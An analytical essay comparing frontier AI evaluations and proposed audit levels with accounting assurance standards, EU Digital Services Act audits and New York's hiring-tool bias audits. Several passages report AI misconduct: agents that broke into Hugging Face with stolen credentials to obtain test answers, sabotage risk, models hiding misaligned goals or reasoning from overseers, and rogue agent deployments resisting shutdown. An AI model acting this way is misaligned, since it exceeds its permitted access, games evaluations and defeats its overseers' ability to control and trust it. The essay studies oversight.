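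The duration and depth of access of METR's work fit AAL-2, but its subject is much narrower, because an AAL-2 auditor would also examine safeguards, safety documents and release decisions. The public version also omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Accountants do not publish their working papers either, but their readers can rely on professional standards for how much evidence an opinion requires, while METR's readers have no such standard.

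### What "limited assurance" means at AAL-1

Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 engagements "are not enough to qualify as audits according to some standards in other domains". They still treat such engagements as the starting point for frontier AI auditing because they provide meaningful evidence beyond a developer's self-assessment.

They cite a standard that the PCAOB wrote for audits of financial statements. No examination of an AI model could meet it, so failing to meet it is not a strong objection. The comparison with the profession's limited assurance is a more serious objection, because Brundage and colleagues borrowed that term for AAL-1 and use it for something weaker.

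The biggest difference is that AAL-1 auditors take what the developer tells them largely at face value, while an assurance practitioner cannot rely on written representations in that way, even for limited assurance. The AAL-1 team's own tests are direct evidence, so a conclusion confined to those tests might be acceptable. It probably would not be if it also depended on the developer's word, for example that the team had tested the strongest version of the model.

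Brundage and colleagues also allow looser independence rules at AAL-1 than at higher levels, whereas the assurance profession does not relax its independence rules when a practitioner gives less assurance.

The AAL scale also combines how much of the company an auditor examines with how confident she is in her conclusion, which accountants keep separate. A practitioner can give reasonable assurance about one cement plant and none about the rest of the company. On the AAL scale, a team that spent a month measuring one capability extremely well would still be at AAL-1, because it had looked at only one system. This makes sense if the purpose is to judge the company, but readers can't tell from the level how reliable the measurement is.

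The higher levels don't match the profession's two levels neatly either. AAL-2 is closer to accountants' limited assurance because its auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, but they also assume that the company is not deceiving them, which is hard to reconcile with professional scepticism. AAL-3, where the conclusion is "highly likely to be true", looks most like reasonable assurance. AAL-4 has no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that they took the idea partly from arms control verification.

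### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, but they also count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, which is somewhat inconsistent. The review is a surprising example for the view that evaluations are a first level of audit, because METR ran no new capability tests for it.

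Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that its developer did not intend. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses their argument claim by claim. The review has the structure of an attestation engagement because Anthropic had done the measuring and METR gave an opinion on the result.

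METR had good access. From 20 August 2025 its reviewers could read the unredacted report and, soon afterwards, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. They also had sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the internal evidence that one of the models, Claude Opus 4, had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. They asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that silently reduced a dangerous capability.

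The completed checklist was much like a written representation, and METR looked for other evidence, as a practitioner should when given one. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to hide bad reasons from its overseers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR could not directly check some other figures, including Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had increased between models.

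Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR says that Anthropic did not change the text and agreed to link to the review. Anthropic also invited METR to judge publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. METR found them reasonable on balance and accurately marked in the public version.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft. It found no "critical" issues, which it defined as those likely to affect the report's main conclusion. That threshold is roughly equivalent to materiality.

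This is much closer to an assurance engagement than METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main shortcoming is the lack of suitable criteria. METR asked whether the evidence strongly supported each claim, but it had no agreed benchmark for how small a "very low" risk must be or how much evidence would establish one. Another competent reviewer could accept the same facts and reach a different conclusion. METR also did not state a level of assurance. The result resembles a demanding peer review by people who had access to the laboratory's records.

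METR's later work shows why standard forms of conclusion are useful. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In the fuller document, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers object that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees. Anthropic also told the reviewers privately that one set of its experiments had methodological problems, and this made them slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the others. They were "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

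METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. An assurance practitioner with such a serious doubt would have to decide whether to qualify her conclusion, and if she did, the words "except for" would tell readers so. METR's readers have to work out for themselves how much its doubts weaken its agreement. The problem is the form of the review, since METR's May review of another Anthropic report showed that it is willing to reach an unfavourable view.

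### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR itself chose the question and did much of the measuring. The question was whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without humans knowing. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to METR's summary, and the report appeared on 19 May.

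METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that testers had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public facts, such as how the companies were using those models. They could also read the models' chains of thought. METR organised its findings by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Most of this information would be unavailable in a test of a public product, so the exercise avoids some of the abstraction errors that worry Brundage and colleagues.

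According to METR's summary of the project, each company received a private report and had a right of approval over non-public evidence. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The terms were specific to the project, and Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes helping to negotiate the agreements. An accountant, by contrast, would start from a professional standard that the client could not negotiate away.

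METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment. But it did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes METR's warning that this risk "could increase rapidly".

This is structured as a direct engagement, with a defined period and a conclusion that outsiders can read. It goes further than AAL-1 by studying how companies use and monitor their models, though one month is short for AAL-2. METR supplied its own criteria, and terms such as "minimal" and "of significant scale" leave a lot to its judgement. The overall conclusion is about agents in general and the reports on individual companies are private, so outsiders learn little about any one company.

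### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's engagement of August 2026 began with an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the agents spent a weekend using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get the answers to the test. On 26 August METR published its *Brief independent investigation*, which covers how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

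Of METR's three engagements, this is the furthest from assurance. METR was establishing what had happened and why, which does not require a benchmark for OpenAI to meet. An assurance practitioner would need something to measure, such as a claim by OpenAI that it had isolated its agents to a stated standard.

METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership. OpenAI had run the evaluation, so it presumably held most of the records. An investigator in that position has to consider whether she has seen all of them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to detect omissions reliably only at the highest levels of their scale.

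### Audit cards

Better reporting would be easier to achieve than better access or agreed criteria. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", a structured format for the context readers need to interpret an evaluation. A card would identify the evaluators and state the scope of their work, their methods, and the resources and access they had. It would also explain how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the type of access they had.

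METR already publishes much of this. An appendix to its October 2025 review describes how it worked with Anthropic, and outsiders would not otherwise know that the staff interviews had been reduced to one. A completed card would serve roughly the same purpose as the summary of the practitioner's work in an assurance report. It would not supply suitable criteria or an opinion, so even an excellent card would not make an evaluation an audit, despite the card's name.

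### Whether the first level deserves the name

The main objection to AAL-1 is that it applies the word "audit" to work that does not qualify as one. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to two versions of the model, the model's raw reasoning, and the developer's answers to a questionnaire, which comes close to the description of AAL-1. But METR warned readers not to treat the result as robust formal oversight, and it avoids the word "audit" for its own work. The scale would therefore give the evaluation a grander title than METR wanted. The title would not make anyone answerable for mistakes either, and Brundage and colleagues propose a conditional legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith.

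Proponents of this view can reply that stating an audit's level makes its limits visible. They want every audit report to give its scope, exclusions and level, and they list what each level cannot detect. Anyone who reads that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect intentional concealment knows not to rely on it for that. They are aware of the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to do. They also argue that early norms on access and disclosure will shape what later oversight can realistically demand, which is a reason to start with something modest.

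This reply works for people who read the whole report. It is much weaker for a customer or an insurer who hears only that somebody has audited the model. The term "limited assurance" may also mislead accountants, who will expect it to come with evidence and independence that AAL-1 does not require. The profession does not call its own limited assurance work an audit, and American accountants call it a review. Brundage and colleagues could easily do something similar by calling the first level an assessment, which it already is under their own definitions, and keeping "audit" for AAL-2 and above.

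## The view that existing assurance standards should be applied to AI

Brundage and colleagues wrote their own rules on independence, evidence and reporting for their four levels, although accountants already had such rules. Brown thinks this is a mistake. In his May 2026 essay, he says he gets nervous when people working on AI start to redefine independence or what makes an assurance report credible, because the profession has been answering those questions for decades. He thinks AI still needs suitable criteria for judging how a system behaves, and technical methods for applying them.

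Brown also wants guidance on systems whose outputs vary from run to run, since nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample. He thinks legislators are about to repeat work that accountants have already done. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study, due by 1 November, of whether "independent verification organizations" could assess AI models. Brown says the study's questions match ISAE 3000 almost one for one: who is competent to verify, against what criteria, with what evidence, and how they report. But he also says the standard leaves open which criteria to use.

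### The accountancy bodies

The accountants' own organisations make much the same case in *Closing the AI trust gap*, a joint paper published in July 2025 by the AICPA and CPA Canada, the national body for Canadian accountants. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, they complain that people use "AI audit" for very different jobs, some of them done by consultancies that may not follow the same professional standards. The two bodies use the term only for an assurance engagement in the profession's sense.

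Like Brown, they name the lack of suitable criteria as a major obstacle. They suggest that either the responsible party or the engaging party could select the criteria, and that the engaging party should decide whether the criteria are appropriate. A developer that hires its own practitioner is both parties, so it could both choose and approve the criteria. The practitioner would still have to judge whether the criteria were suitable.

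The AICPA (2025) urged the White House to build on the AICPA's attestation standards. It pointed out that an independent outsider reviews licensed accountants' quality systems and work every three years. Capability evaluators lack binding oversight of this kind. The AICPA also suggested that accountants look for criteria in frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after checking that the frameworks are suitable.

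The large firms are also interested. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of EY says that auditors start from outside frameworks like NIST's but have to supplement them, because a system that books holidays and one that helps with heart surgery need very different degrees of precision. EY also wrote a policy paper with ACCA, another global accountancy body. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *EY and ACCA Share New Guidance on AI Assessments*, the paper divides AI assessments into three types: governance, conformity and performance. A capability evaluation is closest to a performance assessment.

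All of these proponents would gain work if their view were adopted. Brown's firm sells audits under ISAE 3000 and lobbied the European Commission to adopt that approach. EY sells assurance. The AICPA represents more than 431,000 members and writes the American standards it recommends. Accounting Today's *CPA Canada calls for AI guardrails* reports that CPA Canada has asked its government for an AI assurance framework. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), its AI expert predicts that many firms now exploring the service will soon be delivering it. These interests give little reason to doubt the proponents' claims about what ISAE 3000 requires, since anyone can read the standard, but more reason to doubt the claim that accountants are "uniquely positioned" to do the work.

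### A capability evaluation as evidence

Brown uses a hiring tool to show why claims must be precise. A practitioner can examine a claim that the tool selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance, measured as a named standard prescribes, whereas the claim that "the system is fair" is too vague to audit.

If a developer announced that its new model "poses no serious cyber risk", an assurance practitioner could not examine the claim as it stands, because the developer hasn't said what counts as serious, who the attacker is or what tools the attacker has. Two careful practitioners could look at the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

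Suppose the developer instead says that the version it released on 1 March solves fewer than 20 of the 100 hacking tasks in a named set when its safety filters are off. A published protocol specifies the tools and time limits, allows ten attempts at each task, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An outside laboratory runs the tests and reports that the model solved 12. The developer is the responsible party, the laboratory is the measurer, and the protocol supplies the criteria.

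The practitioner first checks that the protocol is suitable. She then confirms that the laboratory tested the same model version that the developer released. She picks 25 tasks herself and watches the laboratory rerun them, and the results match. With a cybersecurity expert's help, she reads a sample of the failed attempts and finds that on some tasks a tool crashed before the model could finish. A crash is not evidence that the model lacks the ability, so she has the expert review all 88 failed tasks, and he finds five with this fault.

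If the model had solved all five, the total would have been 17, uncomfortably close to the limit, so she asks the laboratory to fix the tool and repeat those tasks. The model solves two of them, which brings the total to 14. The developer's claim is still true, and she can sign a reasonable assurance conclusion: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that the model solves fewer than 20 of the 100 tasks is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the protocol." If the laboratory had deleted its records, she would probably have had to qualify or disclaim her conclusion.

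An evaluator such as METR could be the laboratory that produces the result or the expert that helps the practitioner check it. The practitioner would have to satisfy herself that the evaluator was competent and objective before using it as her expert. The evaluator should not take both roles in one engagement, because it would then be checking its own result.

The opinion in this example is much more reliable than a bare test score, but it is very narrow. The practitioner has not said that a model solving 14 tasks is safe, or that 20 is a sensible limit. Developers usually set such limits themselves. More specific claims tend to be easier to examine, but they may give a worried regulator little information.

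### The Digital Services Act audits

The European Union has already tried this approach on a large scale. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent auditor assess their compliance with the law every year. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) and required reasonable assurance to make the analysis as rigorous as possible. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation, which EUR-Lex lists as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must then publish the report.

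Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, according to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. The best-known exception was X, formerly Twitter, which hired FTI Consulting.

The auditors were willing to give negative opinions. KPMG, which does these audits itself, covers 23 reports from the second year in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), and 19 of them had a negative overall opinion. The individual opinions were much more favourable, with 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. Platforms most often failed the obligation to notify people promptly of decisions on content they had reported and tell them how to challenge those decisions. An auditor can check this obligation, which is important to users, without understanding how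 an algorithm ranks videos.

Auditors also declined to conclude on some of the most important obligations. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first year EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. EY explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook on these points and might hold contrary evidence. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach.

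Holznagel finds no legal basis for the disclaimer. The case for it is also fairly weak, since EY reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

FTI did reach conclusions about X on matters under investigation, and some were negative. It found, for example, that X had treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach as a way to reduce risk, and had not asked whether the policy might also create risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. The next year it replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the industry group, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the points under investigation. The profession's independence rules did not stop X from changing auditors, and a frontier developer that hired its own auditor could do the same.

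The auditors did not treat these investigations consistently either. According to KPMG, X's auditor issued a negative overall opinion in the second year because of the number of open investigations, even though all its opinions on individual obligations were positive or positive with comments. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

### Procedures and algorithms

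The DSA audits are most relevant to AI where the law required auditors to judge how an algorithm behaves. Holznagel shows that EY, in its YouTube report, stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". He found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors dealt with three obligations on four platforms. All four audits followed ISAE 3000.

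| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are, with reasonable certainty, minors | Said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
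| Do not target ads using sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

Most of these checks establish that a control exists but don't show what the system does to users. For example, an advertiser could reach people with a particular illness without selecting a medical category or typing a banned word, if the platform's algorithm had learned to find them from their behaviour.

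Solarova and colleagues object that the auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave less favorable conclusions than those who made unsupported claims. But KPMG was right to say that it lacked evidence, as an assurance practitioner should. EY's positive conclusion on YouTube is worrying because no published figures support it. EY may have had better evidence than it published, since Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports.

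The platform often set the criteria for its own audit. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY left it to Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place where EY rejected one of Meta's definitions. If "reasonable certainty" about a user's age means the age she typed in, a twelve-year-old who claims to be twenty counts as an adult in the audit. That definition is consistent and easy to check, but it is a poor criterion for finding out whether children are seeing targeted ads.

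Brown takes the DSA as evidence for his view, arguing that the assurance framework worked and the criteria for algorithmic behaviour were missing. He is right about the missing criteria but slightly overstates how well the framework worked. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable should not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The DSA made these audits compulsory, but a developer's request for an opinion on a vague safety claim would usually be voluntary, so a practitioner who followed the standard would have to decline it.

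Better criteria appear to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies now compare their own processes with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub argued that site-wide age verification would push users towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

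Better tests would help too. Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users and analysing what the algorithm shows them. In a study they cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who read only the platform's explanations would not have known that these were false. ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to use this method, although Solarova and colleagues present it as a remedy for the weaknesses of traditional auditing. The results would be evidence within the assurance engagement, as the results of a capability evaluation would be in an engagement on a frontier model.

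### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A developer might prefer to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because certification bodies already offer it. To earn it, a company must show that it has the required policies, responsibilities, risk processes and documentation. Brown considers this valuable but points out that a company with excellent documentation can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. Similarly, a developer could have a committee review every capability test and keep thorough records, yet still release a model that helps people build weapons, because the tests were too weak to reveal this ability.

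Brown wants both the certificate and an examination of the system itself. But the criteria accountants most often mention are about the company. The Journal of Accountancy names ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as criteria auditors can assess an AI system against, and describes both as concerned with governance processes. An accountant who used them could give a sound opinion on how a developer manages risk without learning what its model can do.

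### Skill, fraud and box-ticking

Accountants usually answer the most obvious objection, that they don't know enough about AI, by saying that they hire people who do. The AICPA notes that accountants already work with security specialists on reports about companies' computer controls and with actuaries on financial audits, and Jackson of EY wants an auditor and a technologist to assess the risks together. Brundage and colleagues also accept that auditing organisations could form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise.

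This is a good reply, but the DSA suggests it may not be enough. Holznagel points out that the law requires auditors to have proven technical competence, including in auditing algorithms, and entitles them to all relevant data. The auditors still declined to give assurance on the algorithms. Brown concedes that the people best placed to do the technical work often lack training in assurance, and that people trained in assurance often lack the technical skills.

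Fraud is harder to deal with. A developer that set out to deceive a practitioner could well succeed. Brundage and colleagues think that only an AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception. Auditors can also be dishonest. Albert notes that in late 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

Defenders of the profession can answer that reasonable assurance was never meant to be absolute, and that an AI evaluator who takes the developer's word is even easier to fool. The BDO case slightly supports them, because a regulator found and punished the fakery, whereas no comparable body could fine METR for a bad evaluation. A determined developer could still hide a model, but lying about what a known model can do would be harder if the evaluator tested it directly instead of reading the developer's results.

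The best-supported objection is that auditors end up checking procedure instead of substance. On systemic risk, Albert found that most auditors in the first year checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risk, and avoided judging whether they had assessed the risks correctly. He thinks even FTI's more critical audit was largely procedural. Brown replies that auditors relied on procedure because they had no criteria for judging anything else. That is probably true, but firms that can sell procedural audits have little commercial reason to wait for better criteria. One safeguard would be to require that any opinion about a model's capabilities rest on tests of the model, and that a practitioner who has examined only the developer's processes say so in her conclusion.

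## Bias audits and the view that "audit" need not mean assurance

Social scientists have used the word "audit" since the 1970s for experiments that detect discrimination by landlords and employers, and researchers who study algorithms borrowed it from them. In this tradition an audit is an outside inquiry that exposes harm. The auditor needs neither a client nor the consent of the organisation she examines, and she doesn't sign an opinion for others to rely on. If that is a proper use of the word, an AI test can be an audit even if it falls far short of ISAE 3000's requirements.

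### The audit study

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). In the simplest version, researchers send two testers, one white and one Black, to ask about the same flat. Both give the same income, kind of job and reasons for moving. If landlord after landlord shows the flat to the white tester but tells the Black tester it is taken, the researchers have good evidence of discrimination.

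A correspondence test does the same thing by post. Researchers write equivalent CVs and randomly choose whether each employer sees a name such as Emily or one such as Lakisha. Because the qualifications match and the names are random, a clear gap in replies points to the name as the cause. In-person tests are harder to interpret because two people always differ in more than their race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly bring it about.

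Both kinds of test depend on deception. The landlords and employers don't know that anyone is studying them, and the innocent ones waste time on applicants who don't exist. Sandvig and colleagues think scholars accept the deception because the evidence is so important to society. They contrast these tests with a 2001 study of customer service by a Columbia business professor, who wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming they had given him food poisoning. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

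The cement company knows that an assurance practitioner is coming, opens its records to her and signs a written representation. A tester who asks a landlord about a flat gets no such help, but the landlord cannot prepare for her visit, limit what she sees or approve her report.

### From landlords to algorithms

Sandvig and colleagues begin with SABRE, a computer system owned by American Airlines that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed even when it wasn't the best, and they adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights. The company's president told Congress that favouring its flights was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of airline reservation systems to tell anyone who asked how they ranked flights.

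Disclosure would achieve less today, because even an expert often can't tell from the code what a complicated algorithm will do. Its behaviour also depends on the data it receives. Sandvig and colleagues therefore want researchers to test algorithms from outside, as the housing economists tested landlords. Besides reading the code, researchers could survey users, send a website automated queries, create fake accounts ("sock puppets"), or recruit a crowd of testers. Sandvig and colleagues think recruiting a crowd is the most promising option, partly because automated queries and fake accounts may break American computer-crime law. The simulated users that Solarova and colleagues recommend for the EU's platform audits are sock puppets.

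The housing economists wanted to know how common discrimination was, so no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually investigates one named company, so Sandvig and colleagues expect it to have an "inherently oppositional character". They also distinguish the audit study from financial auditing, and acknowledge that they stretch the word "audit" when they apply it to designs with no random assignment.

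The best-known bias audits tested face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini examined whether publishing those results had changed anything. The three companies in the first test, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

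None of these companies had hired an auditor, and nobody signed an opinion. The comparison makes it fairly likely that publicity caused the improvement, though the first three companies might have fixed their software anyway. Few assurance reports have comparable evidence that they led to improvements.

AI laboratories also use "auditing" to mean searching a model for hidden misbehaviour, such as pursuing a goal it does not reveal. The developer's own staff often do this work, so it can lack even the outsider that an audit study depends on.

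### Exposing harm and supporting reliance

The two traditions disagree about what makes an auditor independent. The AI Now Institute describes a classification by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which first-party auditors are internal, second-party auditors are contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with the company. The accountant who checks the cement company's emissions for a fee is only a second-party auditor under this classification, but she is independent under ISAE 3000 if she meets the ethical rules.

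Writers on AI often use "audit" in both senses without choosing between them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) first describes auditing as experiments that test for discrimination by controlling the factors behind a decision. It then cites, as an example, a British regulator's framework in which an audit is a thorough evaluation of an organisation's procedures and records. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) call the whole field "muddled and imprecise".

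The difference matters most when a test finds nothing wrong. A matched-tester study that finds a landlord discriminating is strong evidence, even without his cooperation. A finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence, because the researchers may have sent too few testers, or tested for race when the landlord was turning away people with children. Audit studies are good for raising doubts about a company but are not designed to remove them, whereas an assurance practitioner has to gather enough evidence to support a favourable statement that a lender can act on.

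The view that "audit" need not mean assurance is therefore right about the word's history and the value of the work. *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a 2021 literature review, treats algorithm auditing as a diagnostic tool, and diagnosis doesn't require formal assurance. The argument is much weaker when a company commissions the test and publishes the result to show that its product is sound. The company is then asking readers to rely on the result, which is the situation the assurance rules were written for. New York City made this kind of test compulsory.

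### How New York's bias audit works

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using software to score or screen people for jobs and promotions unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must include testing the tool for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. Disparate impact means that one group does worse than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

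The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote rules that turn this into arithmetic. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moved forward. She then calculates the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 60 of the women.

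| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |

A woman was two-thirds as likely as a man to advance. The auditor also calculates this ratio for each racial and ethnic group, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. In the city's example, this produces 23 ratios for one tool.

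Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides those shares in the same way. This method can miss disparities among the top scorers. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants and all of them are men.

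The employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. The employer must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data but must explain why.

### What a ratio of 0.67 means in law

The city sets no passing score, so a ratio of 0.67 is not a failure under Local Law 144. The city's June 2023 guidance confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on the results. One of the city's worked examples, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, the employer in that example could publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

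People usually compare these ratios with 0.8, the threshold in a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) explains that federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example above, the tool would have had to select 72 women instead of 60 to reach 0.8. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination.

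New York based its calculation on the same federal guidelines but left out the threshold. The four-fifths rule therefore has no formal role in a bias audit, but it has a large informal one. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths, gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so its lawyers may well prefer a small city fine to publishing the ratio. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for a later one, though each day of use counts as a separate violation.

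### The bias audit against the checklist

Bias audits have most of the parties that an assurance engagement requires. The employer is responsible for its use of the tool, a separate auditor examines it, and the summary is for job seekers. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. These rules are sensible but less detailed than the accountants' code, and they don't specifically address gifts, family ties or jobs the auditor has recently left.

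The criteria look better than those for any capability evaluation, because the city has fixed the formula by law. The lack of a passing score isn't a defect in itself. The cement company's protocol had no limit on emissions either, and a financial auditor doesn't decide whether profits are high enough. A practitioner could give an opinion that an employer had calculated its ratios as the rules require. She could presume the formula suitable because it came from a regulation, unless something suggested otherwise.

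Under the city's definition, the auditor divides by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 bias audits and found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of them, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. The formula is therefore less reliable than it looks. The median rule also makes the criteria incomplete, because it leaves out the score at which the employer starts rejecting people.

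The rules on evidence are weak. The auditor must normally use records of the tool's past decisions, which the employer or vendor supplies, and several employers may pool their data. The city lets employers limit the data to a region or period, although the summary should explain why. It doesn't require the auditor to check that the records are complete or to examine the software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. While the rules were still in draft, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in a comment published by the City of New York that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would show whether an auditor had done the job properly.

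A bias audit also needs no conclusion. The auditor must produce a set of numbers, but doesn't have to give an opinion on them or a level of assurance. Employers don't have to publish the auditor's name, though nearly all do, and Gerchick and colleagues could identify the auditor in all but 3.4% of the audits.

Auditors must meet the definition of independence but no other professional standard. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. One of the 19 online comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* argued that the auditors in this new market should be regulated too, but the final rules did not regulate them. The law's penalties fall on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor who gets the ratios wrong faces no penalty from the city.

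The bias audit is therefore very similar to an agreed-upon procedures engagement, except that the city, rather than the client and the practitioner, chose the steps. An accountant doing the same calculation would also have to follow her profession's rules on ethics and quality, and she would avoid calling it an audit. The law sets only a minimum, however, and its phrase "impartial evaluation" leaves an auditor free to do more.

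### What employers published

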